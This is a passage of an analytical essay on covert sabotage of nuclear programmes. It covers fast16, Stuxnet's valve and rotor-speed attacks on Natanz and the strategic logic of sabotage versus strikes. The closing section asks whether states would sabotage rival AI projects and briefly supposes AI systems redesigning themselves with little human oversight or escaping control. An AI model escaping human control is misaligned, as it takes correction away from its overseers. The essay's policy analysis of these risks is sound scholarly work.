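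The evidence about the target is also circumstantial. Albright points to Iran because of the timing, the access the attackers would have needed and the focus on uranium, but he does not exclude North Korea or Syria. Iranian researchers were also using both programs at the time. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the first public analysis of the code, dates its main parts to July and August 2005. US intelligence later concluded that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, whereas Israeli and German intelligence believed that it had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks a much smaller effort continued, mostly on computers, which would have made simulations one of the few things left to sabotage. If the US assessment was right, however, there may have been few Iranian bomb designers for fast16 to mislead.

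The best clue to who made fast16 comes from tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2017. One tool included a list of software that the agency's hackers might come across on other people's computers, and the entry for fast16 read "nothing to see here". This suggests that the NSA or an ally made it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier calls it "probably US in origin" (Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*), while Zetter thinks the United States, Israel or another ally was responsible.

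SentinelOne points out that a second calculation on a separate system would have exposed the tampering. The designers had little reason to run one, because few people in 2005 suspected that a computer might be giving them false physics results. Documents that Israel took from Iran in 2018 show that the weapons project had already run into design problems before 2003, so more bad results would not have seemed surprising. The same method could work against other projects that depend on long computations, including AI.

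### Valves and rotors

The fast16 and Stuxnet projects overlapped, according to Zetter's chronology. The people behind Stuxnet registered internet addresses for it in November 2005, showed in a test in the United States in early 2006 that it could work, and got it into Iran in the autumn of 2007. SentinelOne puts fast16 five years before Stuxnet, which is true only if one counts from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Most specialists attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

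Their target was the enrichment plant at Natanz, which used a centrifuge called the IR-1, an aluminium tube that spins about 1,000 times a second. The spin throws uranium hexafluoride gas outwards, and the heavier molecules collect near the wall slightly more than the lighter ones. Small scoops then draw off one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. At Natanz the gas passed through cascades of 164 centrifuges, and 18 cascades made up a module.

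The first version of Stuxnet misused valves meant to protect the plant's centrifuges. A centrifuge that breaks at full speed releases a burst of hot gas that can wreck its neighbours, so fast-acting valves isolate it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes how the code closed these valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade while gas kept flowing in. The pressure in the other 54 could rise until some of the gas solidified on the wall of the spinning tube. An uneven layer would make the tube wobble and hit its casing.

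The code did this in only six of a module's 18 cascades. The Institute estimated that an attack might break up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or 54 at the very most. That was enough to damage the plant but perhaps too little to make its operators suspect an attack.

This restraint also makes it hard to tell whether the first version worked. Up to 20 percent of the centrifuges broke in the plant's first phase, which is close to what the Institute's analysis would predict, but inexperienced operators could have broken as many. Natanz also used unusually large amounts of gas relative to the enriched uranium it made during most of 2007, and again from late 2008 into 2009, when the output per machine fell sharply. The 2007 figures are weak evidence because, by Zetter's dates, most of that year had passed before Stuxnet reached Iran.

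The attackers later switched from tampering with valves to changing the rotors' speed, probably because they wanted to destroy more machines. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, explain how the second version worked. The rotor of an IR-1 centrifuge nominally spins at 1,064 turns a second, which moves its wall at 334 metres a second, and the aluminium fails at about 440 to 450. The code set the motor controllers to speed the rotors up towards 1,410 turns a second, a wall speed of 443 metres a second, for 15 minutes. About four weeks later it slowed the rotors for 50 minutes and then returned them to normal speed, which could also shake them apart.

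A 15-minute attack may have been too short for the centrifuges to reach the top speed in the code, but the speeds they did reach could have been high enough to break the rotors. The long gaps between attacks suggest that Stuxnet's designers wanted a steady run of puzzling failures. Schneier's *More Stuxnet News* cites a New York Times report that Stuxnet recorded the readings from normal operation and played them back to the operators during an attack. The operators could count the broken machines afterwards, but they could not see the cause on their screens.

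### A thousand broken machines

Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009, its most up to then. Over the next few months, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of them, 11 to 12 percent. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10 percent of the IR-1s could break in a normal year, or up to about 220 every three months at a plant this size. If all 1,000 broke within three months, the failure rate was more than four times that.

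Yet Iran made enriched uranium faster between November 2009 and February 2010 than in the months before, and it kept up that rate for months afterwards. This is probably partly because many of the broken machines had not been producing anything. In early November 2009, only 24 cascades at Natanz were enriching uranium, with about 3,900 centrifuges, fewer than half of those installed. In the most heavily damaged module, six cascades were enriching and 12 were spinning without uranium. Three months later, six were still enriching, but the operators had disconnected 11 others.

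The damage may also have started earlier than the replacements suggest. That module had 12 cascades enriching in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. If Stuxnet caused this decline too, Iran lost production that a count of replaced machines leaves out. Albright and colleagues note that output was still far below the level the centrifuges were designed for, and that during 2010 the plant needed more gas for each kilogram it enriched. In November 2010 Iran briefly stopped enriching at Natanz without saying why. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, asked whether Stuxnet was the reason.

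Some of this may have had nothing to do with Stuxnet. A batch of badly made parts could also have broken many centrifuges at once, and Albright and his colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls that the code was written to attack. But President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that enemies had used software to create problems "for a limited number of our centrifuges". He had strong reasons to avoid admitting any damage, so the attack almost certainly broke some machines.

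### Four months or two years

In June 2012 David Sanger reported in The New York Times that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years. Outside specialists soon challenged this. The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded in 2013 that Stuxnet had at best caused "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". An analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, quotes Lindsay and reports that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013.

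Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, questioned Stuxnet's effectiveness in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). The paper's summary calls the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive", and says that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was badly timed and may even have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), one of her reasons was that the worm exposed weaknesses that Iran would otherwise have missed. Datamation quotes another, that Iran moved closer to a bomb "while the world thought its nuclear programme had been set back".

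Her case that the damage was small is stronger than her case that Iran gained from Stuxnet. Iran enriched more uranium after 2010 than before, but it was already expanding Natanz, so enrichment would have risen without Stuxnet too. Iran did learn to protect its computers, but that would be a net gain only if the protection prevented a later attack that did more harm than Stuxnet, and nobody has shown that it did.

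The plant's records allow a rough check on the length of the delay. In late 2007 Iran was working on its first module of 2,952 centrifuges, and two years later it had 8,692, so it was adding roughly 2,900 a year. At that pace, replacing 1,000 would take about four months. But by the end of 2010 Natanz had about 8,000, fewer than a year earlier. On that measure the expansion fell at least a year behind, even though the working machines kept enriching uranium.

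Stuxnet was only one possible cause of that lost year. Sanctions had also left Iran short of foreign parts, and many of its installed centrifuges were not yet enriching uranium. A draft report by Albright's institute, quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), found that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

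A delay of four months to a year therefore seems more likely than two years. The two-year estimate could still be right if officials were comparing Iran's progress with its plans rather than its past pace, but they did not publish their reasoning. These are also estimates of lost enrichment, which may not have delayed a bomb by the same amount of time.

Rebecca Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, concluded that Stuxnet very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, and The New York Times reported that Israel had tested the worm on almost identical ones. Iran had to replace cheap, old-fashioned centrifuges and clean its computers. But Slayton also found that each side probably valued success at around a hundred times what it spent, so the cost probably mattered little to either government.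 For Washington, the benefits included a better chance of persuading Israel not to bomb Natanz.

Lindsay has since moved away from judging Stuxnet as a single act of cyber war, and in a talk at the Hertie School in Berlin he presented it as part of two decades of covert campaigns. Stuxnet, doctored parts, sanctions and the first killings of scientists all affected the same programme within a few years, so any estimate of the delay caused by Stuxnet alone is partly a guess.

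### Making a state doubt itself

Counting centrifuges may also miss part of what the attackers wanted. One participant told Sanger that the failures were supposed to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid". For months Iranian engineers could not find the cause, and managers shut down large groups of centrifuges and fired scientists. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) argues that such self-doubt can lead a state to give up a project it could have completed.

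In their model, a state cannot observe its chance of success and has to judge it from its results. A rival threatens sanctions unless the state gives up, and may also secretly sabotage the project, which makes the results worse. Suppose a bomb is worth 100 to the state, sanctions would cost it 40 and its true chance of success is 60 percent. Trying is then worth 60, which is more than the cost of sanctions, so the state carries on. If sabotage makes its chance look like 30 percent and it suspects nothing, trying seems to be worth only 30, so it gives up.

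The deception fails if the state suspects sabotage strongly enough. If the state thinks there is an even chance of sabotage, it averages 30 and 60 percent, gets 45 percent and carries on. In this example, it carries on whenever it puts the chance of sabotage above one in three.

The deception is probably more fragile than that, because the model does not account for bad results being a reason to suspect sabotage. An apparent chance of 30 percent is more likely with a saboteur than without one. If the state began by thinking all levels of ability equally likely, it would carry on as long as its initial estimate of the chance of sabotage was above one in five.

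Once the state knows about the sabotage, it corrects for it, and the attacker may be worse off than if it had never had the weapon. Suppose the true chance of success is 30 percent. A state that suspected nothing would see this and give up, with no sabotage needed. But a state that is certain of sabotage doubles the figure to 60 percent and continues. The attacker then has to carry out real sabotage just to bring the state's estimate back down to 30 percent. Vićić and colleagues conclude that governments with such weapons have a strong interest in hiding them, and that governments without them should be careful not to seem to have them.

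Iran's behaviour after Stuxnet became public fits this part of the argument. When an explosion hit Natanz in April 2021, Iran quickly suspected sabotage, and its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, told members of parliament that the attack would strengthen Iran's position in the nuclear talks then under way. He was speaking to a domestic audience, but there were no reports of engineers blaming one another, as they had after the earlier failures.

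Zetter argues, however, that Stuxnet went on harming the programme after its discovery in 2010 because Iranian engineers could no longer trust their computers, much as they had come to distrust imported parts. The revelations about fast16 may similarly lead weapon designers to distrust their simulations.

Vićić and colleagues also suggest that Stuxnet helped bring Iran to the talks that produced the 2015 nuclear deal. They point out that Iran became more willing to negotiate in the years after the operation began, though they accept that nobody can know what would have happened without it. The timing only weakly supports their argument, because most of the serious bargaining took place after 2010, when Iran knew about the sabotage and was adding thousands of centrifuges. Its government then had little reason to doubt that its engineers could enrich uranium. Severe oil sanctions and Hassan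 Rouhani's election as president in 2013 are more convincing explanations.

### An attempt on North Korea

Reuters reported in May 2015, citing people familiar with the operation, that the United States had also tried to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme with a relative of Stuxnet, at about the same time as the attack on Iran. The attempt failed because the Americans could not reach the computers that ran the weapons programme. North Korea has very few connections to the outside world and admits few foreigners. Natanz was also cut off from the internet, but according to Zetter, the attackers had an agent who could get inside.

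A later campaign may have targeted North Korea's missiles. In 2017 The New York Times reported on American efforts to make missiles fail before or just after launch, at a time when only one of eight tests of a new missile had succeeded. Specialists disagree about whether sabotage contributed to the failures, because new missiles often fail. Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered a search for American sabotage after the last failure, though in public he celebrated his missile scientists and built them luxury apartments.

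Vićić and colleagues think Kim did this because he knew about Stuxnet and so did not blame his own people for the failures. Kim may have had other reasons to honour them, and if there was no sabotage, the case does not test the theory. Either way, the failures did not make him give up, and North Korea now appears to be mass-producing intermediate-range missiles.

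## Does covert action replace military strikes or lead to them?

The United States tried to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme and failed, but did not bomb its nuclear sites. The United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's programme for nearly two decades and then bombed it. Supporters of covert action can argue that it delayed the bombing and gave diplomats time to work. Critics can reply that it pushed Iran into steps that later alarmed Iran's enemies, and that Israel's spies meanwhile learned what they needed for an open attack.

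### Acting on weak suspicion

The earlier rule for when a strike is worthwhile also applies to choosing between strikes and sabotage. As before, q is the chance of a bomb if nobody acts, and the loss from a bomb is 100, so the expected loss is 100q. Suppose the attacker loses 2 by using sabotage, which averts a tenth of the expected loss. The net gain is 10q − 2, so sabotage is better than doing nothing when q is above 0.2. If the attacker loses 20 by striking and averts half the expected loss, the net gain is 50q − 20. A strike is then better than doing nothing when q is above 0.4, but better than sabotage only when q is above 0.45.

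Sabotage therefore suits a government that suspects a rival without being sure. At q = 0.3, sabotage brings a gain of 1, while a strike would bring a loss of 5. But sabotage replaces a strike only when q is between 0.4 and 0.45. When q is between 0.2 and 0.4, the government would otherwise have done nothing, so sabotage is an additional attack. Counting every act of sabotage as an avoided strike overstates how many strikes it prevents.

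Sabotage replaces more strikes when open war looks very damaging. If a strike means a loss of 40, it is worthwhile when the probability of a bomb is above 0.8 but better than sabotage only above 0.95, so even a government that is nearly certain of a bomb may prefer sabotage. President George W. Bush seems to have been in a similar position. According to *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), his administration reviewed its military options several times and concluded that a strike would inflame a region already at war, with uncertain results.

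### Why secrecy keeps the cost down

Sabotage is less likely than a strike to provoke retaliation, partly because both sides can keep quiet about it. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rivals sometimes both conceal an operation, even when each knows what the other is doing. American intelligence knew that Soviet pilots were fighting Americans in the Korean War, but Washington kept it secret because an angry public might have demanded a wider war. A government whose centrifuges are sabotaged can likewise call the damage an accident and avoid pressure to retaliate.

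Iran first denied that Stuxnet had hit its enrichment plants and then said it had contained the worm. It later seems to have retaliated with a cyberattack of its own, which did serious damage but fell far short of a missile attack. In 2012, hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco.

Secrecy also limits what sabotage can achieve. Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, point out that an operation small enough to deny is usually too small to force a government to change course. They think sabotage works mainly by making other tools, such as sanctions, diplomacy or war, more effective. On that view, it can help bring about a settlement or an invasion, depending on which the attacker is pursuing.

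Some scholars go further and describe cyberattacks as a way for governments to release pressure that might otherwise lead to war. In *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, Aanonsen (2025) surveys this work and objects that much of it rests on assumptions that developed around Stuxnet itself. The objection has some merit, because the public history of Stuxnet comes from a few journalists and their anonymous sources, and officials who took part had an obvious reason to describe it as an alternative to war.

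### Holding Israel back

According to those officials, Washington wanted Stuxnet to restrain Israel as well as slow Iran. Sanger reports that the Americans brought Israel into the operation partly for its skills and intelligence on Natanz, and partly to discourage it from bombing Iran. Several officials told him that the Israelis would believe the sabotage was working only if they were deeply involved. President Obama told aides that if the operation failed, Israel might attack before sanctions and diplomacy had time to work. The Diplomat's *The Trick to Sabotaging Iran* (2011) had suggested a similar motive before these accounts appeared.

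Israel did not bomb Iran in those years, but covert action is not the only possible explanation. The New York Times' *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?* reports that in Bush's last year in office, his administration refused to give Israel the bunker-busting bombs it needed. It also cites the memoirs of Ehud Barak, the former Israeli defence minister, who wrote that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu nearly ordered an attack three times and came closest in 2012, two years after Stuxnet became public.

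In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Barak explained why the attacks did not happen. The head of the army would not say that his forces were ready, two ministers changed their minds, and a joint exercise with American troops came at the wrong time. His reasons did not include sabotage having made a strike unnecessary. Stuxnet may have reassured the Israelis for a while, especially before 2010, when they could see it breaking centrifuges. If so, that reassurance faded at about the same time as the damage to Natanz.

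### Time for the 2015 deal

If sabotage did help to prevent an Israeli attack, its greatest benefit may have been the nuclear deal of 2015. The New York Times reported that many of Obama's aides believed sabotage had played a critical part in persuading Iran to accept limits. Derasat's *Unstated Factor in Iran Talks* says officials privately called sabotage "the other big stick" besides sanctions.

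The delay itself probably did little to help the negotiators. Stuxnet seems to have delayed Iran's programme by between four months and a year, mostly around 2010. Iran signed an interim agreement in November 2013, when it had more than twice as many centrifuges as at the end of 2010. Without the sabotage it might have had a few thousand more, but that probably wouldn't have ruled out the later deal that removed about two-thirds of them.

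Rovner and colleagues suggest a better explanation, though they say only that sabotage "at best" helped. Iranian leaders may have concluded that foreign spies would catch them if they broke an agreement. Cheating would then have been worth less to them, so they would have given up less by accepting limits. The other side could also have trusted Iran's promise more, which would have eased the commitment problem a little. No Iranian document published so far shows that Iran's leaders reasoned this way.

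Critics expected sabotage to damage diplomacy. Maher (2012), in *The Covert War against Iran’s Nuclear Program*, accepted that sabotage was meant to gain time for negotiations and sanctions but judged it increasingly self-defeating. He predicted it would make a compromise harder by deepening suspicion between Washington and Tehran. The interim agreement came a year later, so either the suspicion mattered less than he thought or sanctions and a new Iranian president outweighed it.

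The talks did not depend on an end to the sabotage either. The Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace, lists attacks from 2010 to 2012 and again from 2018, with none in between. But Tamir Pardo, who led the Mossad during the negotiations, said in an interview for the book *Target Tehran* that Israel kept up its sabotage between 2013 and 2015, according to Informed Comment (2023). If he is right, the operations were too small or too well hidden to disrupt the talks, as Carson's argument would predict.

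### Sixty percent

The best evidence that sabotage can make matters worse comes from April 2021. On 6 April the United States and Iran began indirect talks in Vienna on restoring the 2015 deal. On 11 April an explosion cut the power at Natanz. The next day Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif promised to replace the damaged centrifuges with "even more advanced and sophisticated machines", in a letter that The Iran Primer (2021) published. On 13 April Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent and install 1,000 more centrifuges.

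Iranian officials openly linked the explosion to their decision to enrich uranium to 60%. BBC News' *Iran to enrich uranium to 60% after 'wicked' nuclear site attack* (2021) reports that President Hassan Rouhani said the attackers had wanted Iran to come to the talks empty-handed, but that it would now come "with an even fuller hand". Israel had neither confirmed nor denied involvement. But Israeli public radio, citing intelligence sources, had attributed the attack to the Mossad, so Rouhani would have struggled to call it an accident.

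Iran also had motives besides retaliation. It had already started enriching to 20 percent in January to pressure the United States over sanctions, and in February its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had said it might go to 60 percent if the country needed to. A week after the announcement, the government said the purpose was to show its technical ability and that it could quickly reverse the step if the United States lifted sanctions, according to Oman Observer's *Iran says 60% enrichment meant to show N-prowess, is reversible* (2021). The explosion probably prompted Iran to take a step it was already considering.

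*Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?* (2021), published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also described the decision mainly as a political message. Iran used a small pilot plant above ground, which the explosion had apparently not damaged, and within days cut the number of centrifuges making the material. SIPRI added that uranium enriched to 60 percent could not make a useful nuclear explosive. Specialists disagree on this, and *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* says Iran could use such uranium directly in a crude device.

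The talks survived, and six rounds between April and June produced the outline of an agreement, according to the International Crisis Group. But the two sides never completed it, and Iran kept enriching. At the initial rate of 9 grams an hour, it would have made about 79 kilograms a year. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms. The explosion only partly explains the stockpile, since Iran also expanded production in 2022 in response to a censure by the IAEA's board. Still, the enrichment, which began as a reversible gesture, had produced the material that most worried Israel and the United States.

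A response like this can change the attacker's choice. In the example above, at q = 0.4, sabotage gains 2 and a strike gains nothing. If the target's response raises q to 0.5, another round of sabotage gains 3 but a strike gains 5. An attacker that was right to choose sabotage the first time may then choose a strike, even if the sabotage destroyed everything it targeted.

### What the agents prepared

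When Israel attacked openly on 13 June 2025, some of its weapons were already inside Iran. Israeli officials later told reporters that Mossad agents had smuggled in drones and other weapons in the preceding months. The agents used them to hit air defences and missile launchers while Israeli aircraft attacked. The officials had reason to exaggerate, because they wanted Iranian leaders to fear that more agents remained. But Iranian police also said they had found drones and explosives in a workshop south of Tehran.

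Israel also needed the kind of intelligence it had been gathering for years. To kill nine scientists at the start of the war, it had to know where each of them slept. In 2018 its agents had stolen some 50,000 pages and 163 discs from the archive of Iran's old weapons programme, which was kept in a Tehran warehouse. Most of the scientists Israel killed in 2025 had worked on that programme, so the archive may have helped to identify them. It is less clear how many of the agents had earlier worked on sabotage, and Israel would have recruited spies in Iran even if it had never planned any.

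Sabotage had also weakened Hezbollah, Iran's most important ally. In September 2024 thousands of its members' pagers exploded, killing at least 12 people and injuring thousands. Rovner and colleagues argue that the damage to the group's communications and the resulting confusion helped Israel's invasion of Lebanon soon afterwards. Iran had counted on Hezbollah's rockets to deter an attack on its territory, so the sabotage also helped reduce the expected retaliation for bombing Iran.

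In the example, suppose that agents and good intelligence raise the share of the loss that a strike averts from 0.5 to 0.6, and that weaker retaliation and air defences reduce the harm to the attacker from 20 to 15. A strike is then better than doing nothing when q is above 0.25, and better than sabotage when q is above 0.26. Sabotage is now the best choice only for q between 0.2 and 0.26, whereas before it was best up to 0.45. Years of covert work can therefore remove much of the reason to prefer it to a strike.

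Covert action continued after the bombing began. Perkovich and Levite describe cyber operations as potentially "a substitute, a precursor, and a complement" to older kinds of operation, and much of Israel's campaign fits that description. A paper from The Washington Institute had predicted that a preventive attack on Iran would open a long campaign of strikes and covert action. Shortly before the second war, Eisenstadt expected Israel to use covert action, and if necessary military strikes, against Iran's rebuilding.

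### Deeper sites and fewer inspectors

A country can learn from an attack where its defences are weak. The 2020 explosion at Natanz led Iran to dig at Pickaxe Mountain, and after the 2021 drone attack on Karaj, Iran moved machines from that site to an underground hall at Natanz. During the Stuxnet attacks, Iran no longer trusted its instruments, so it posted people inside the Natanz plant to radio back what they saw. An Iranian member of parliament said that the explosives used in April 2021 had arrived in equipment returning from repair abroad. If so, Iran had good reason to search such shipments or do its own repairs.

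These precautions delayed Iran and cost it money, which the saboteurs could count as part of their success. But burying a plant protects it better against aircraft than against a disloyal employee. The hall that lost power in the April 2021 explosion was already underground. An attacker that sees its target digging may therefore rely more on agents. Or it may want to bomb before the new site is ready, which is the danger at Pickaxe Mountain.

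Fear of sabotage also gives a government a reason to keep inspectors away, because inspections can help a saboteur even if nobody leaks a secret. Sanger writes that the IAEA's cameras at Natanz recorded some of the damage from Stuxnet and showed workers carting away centrifuges that had seemed to be working well. Outside specialists used the agency's published centrifuge counts to estimate the damage, and an attacker could do the same to decide whether to attack again.

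In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA's members that it was refusing access partly because information from inspections could reach the United States, which sits on the agency's board, and help it plan attacks. It also pointed to the American reward for information on Iran's nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, said blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring would reverse cause and effect.

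The argument is plausible but explains only part of Iran's behaviour. Iran had built Natanz in secret before anyone is known to have sabotaged its centrifuges. By 2026 it also had more to fear from bombs than from saboteurs. Sabotage probably strengthened an existing habit of secrecy and made that secrecy easier for Iranian officials to defend.

### Reading the dates

The order of events in Iran fits both the view that covert action replaces military strikes and the view that it leads to them. Stuxnet reached Natanz in the autumn of 2007, and Israel did not bomb Iran until June 2025. A gap of nearly 18 years is hard to explain if sabotage leads quickly to war. But American opposition, Israel's doubts about its own forces and the 2015 deal could explain much of the gap even if sabotage did nothing to delay the strikes.

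Cases from other countries do little to answer the question. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor 26 months after the explosion in the French warehouse. It bombed Syria's reactor without any known sabotage beforehand, while the United States tried to sabotage North Korea's programme and never bombed it. A state that greatly fears a rival's bomb is likely to use both methods, so finding them together does not show that one caused the other. There are also too few cases to separate the effect of sabotage from the effect of that fear.

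Before either war, Horschig warned that Israel's covert operations could push its conflict with Iran into the open. But when Iran first attacked Israel directly, in April 2024, it was responding to the bombing of its Damascus consulate rather than to nuclear sabotage. Hezbollah's defeat, new intelligence about weapons research and Trump's willingness to allow an attack were also major reasons why Israel attacked in 2025.

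The case that sabotage made the 2025 attack easier to carry out is therefore stronger than the case that it led Israel to decide to attack. Sabotage also pushed Iran towards enriching uranium to 60 percent, though Iran had other reasons to do so. The evidence that sabotage prevented a strike is strongest for the years before 2010, but even for those years it rests mainly on what American officials said they hoped to achieve.

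### Something to do with the time

A delay is worth little if nobody uses it. Suppose a government gives a loss 5 percent less weight for each year that it is put off. Delaying a bomb by a year then averts 5q, so sabotage that costs 2 is worthwhile only when q is above 0.4. A four-month delay averts at most 1.7, which is always less than the sabotage costs. To avert a tenth of the loss, as in the first example, the delay would have to be about two years. Estimates of the delay from Stuxnet range from four months to two years, so this calculation alone isn't enough to tell whether it was worthwhile.

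The result changes if the extra year gives negotiators a one-in-five chance of ending the programme for good. That averts a further 19q, so the same sabotage is worth doing once q is above about 0.08. A government could also use the year to improve its intelligence or persuade other countries to join in sanctions. It needs a plan for using the year, and the sabotage must not ruin that plan. The United States had such a plan between 2010 and 2015, when it was building up sanctions that it was prepared to lift in exchange for limits on the nuclear programme.

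Israel was suspected of causing the 2021 explosion at Natanz, and the White House denied any part in it. The United States was trying to restore the nuclear deal, which Netanyahu opposed, and Zarif accused Israel of trying to block it. Israel may have valued a few months' delay to Iran's programme in any case, but American negotiators now had to deal with uranium enriched to 60 percent.

The target can also use the time that sabotage gains. After the explosion of July 2020, the United States had no serious negotiations with Iran that a few more months could have helped, while Iran used the time to recover and build underground.

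## Would a state have reason to attack a rival's AI project?

In March 2025, three months before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants, three Americans predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) that governments would have similar reasons to attack one another's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. They define superintelligence as AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

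### A danger whether or not the builder keeps control

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state racing to build superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the AI. If the state lost control, an AI that outperforms every human expert would endanger all countries, including the state's allies. If it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. The paper therefore expects rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Building carefully would not reassure them, because the state could use an AI that reliably obeys it against them.

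In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that rivals should most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors with little human oversight. The builder could pull far ahead within months, but would also run its greatest risk of losing control. They think a superintelligence might design weapons that overcome nuclear deterrence, but they put more weight on speed, since the leading state could field new inventions faster than its rivals could respond. They do not think promises would reassure rivals. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

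The fear of domination is a case of the commitment problem. The fear that a rival will lose control is different, because the builder would suffer too and so has its own reasons to be careful. Another state might still attack if it thought the builder was ignoring the danger, but it would gain little safety if it then continued a similar project of its own.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends turning the expected sabotage into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states say what they will not tolerate, agree on a ladder of responses and let one another check what they are doing. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that *Superintelligence Strategy* does not make clear whether it is describing what states will do or what they should do. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that states have a motive for sabotage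 with or without MAIM, and that MAIM is meant to make their behaviour less volatile. If the motive is weak, however, governments that adopt MAIM would be making threats where there had been none.

### What a rival would have to believe

In the two-period model of preventive war, state A attacks a rising state B if 2p − 1 − p′ is greater than the two sides' combined war costs, where p is A's chance of winning a war now and p′ is its chance once B has the new weapon. If China is A, the United States is B, and they are evenly matched, then p is 0.5 and 2p − 1 − p′ equals −p′. This can't be greater than the war costs, so A never attacks, even if superintelligence would cut p′ to zero.

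This result depends on two features of the model, neither of which suits AI well. B can avoid war by giving A the whole of today's prize, which no American government would do. The model also gives the later period no more weight than the present one, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues fear lasting domination. If the future is worth nine times as much as the present, A attacks when 10p − 1 − 9p′ is greater than the cost of war. With p at 0.5 and p′ at zero, this expression equals 4, so A would attack if war cost less than four times today's prize. If p′ fell only to 0.4, the expression would equal 0.4, and a war costing 0.4 times today's prize would be enough to deter A.

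Nobody has data from which to estimate p′. When Israel worried about an Iraqi bomb, it knew what an atomic bomb could do, but a state worried about a rival's AI project would know less about what the AI could do.

The risks of an attack are easier to judge. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in 1981, while China and the United States can destroy each other's cities. Suppose a leader thinks that being dominated would be exactly as bad as a nuclear war. Leaving other drawbacks aside, attacking the rival's project is then worthwhile only if the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war is smaller than q × d. Here q is the chance that the project would otherwise end in domination, and d is the share of that danger that the attack removes. If both are 0.5, the leader can accept up to a 25 percent risk of nuclear war.

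A careful leader would probably put q much lower. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list three claims that America's adversaries might doubt: that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use that advantage to threaten their survival. If each has an even chance of being true, q is 12.5 percent and the acceptable risk of nuclear war falls to about 6 percent.

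The danger of losing control raises these figures. Suppose the project has a 50 percent chance of producing superintelligence, which then has a 20 percent chance of escaping control. If it stays under control, there is a 25 percent chance that it proves decisive and its owner uses it to dominate. If escape would be as bad as domination, q is 20 percent and the acceptable risk is 10 percent. A quiet cyberattack is much less likely to start a nuclear war than a missile strike on American soil, so the same leader might order the cyberattack and reject the missile strike.

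*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the paper argues that a government might do so again to prevent a decisive advantage, especially if a rival's AI systems were evidently improving themselves. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike even though he had photographs of the missile sites, which shows how much evidence leaders may want before they attack.

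### Whether a lead would be decisive

Wildeford and Delaney, who work on AI policy, doubt that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the others. They estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States and saw no sudden jump in AI abilities that would have widened the gap. They also think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Stealing a model only requires copying its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Finally, they think a nuclear-armed state could probably protect its weapons well enough to retaliate.

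James Fearon, whose 1995 article explained preventive war as a commitment problem, makes the nuclear argument in more detail in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). His argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of mental work, but he means it to cover superintelligence too. To be safe from a rival's nuclear weapons, a state would have to destroy them all in a single strike or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

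A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon does not see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its plan of attack by tossing a coin in private. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb already smuggled into a city.

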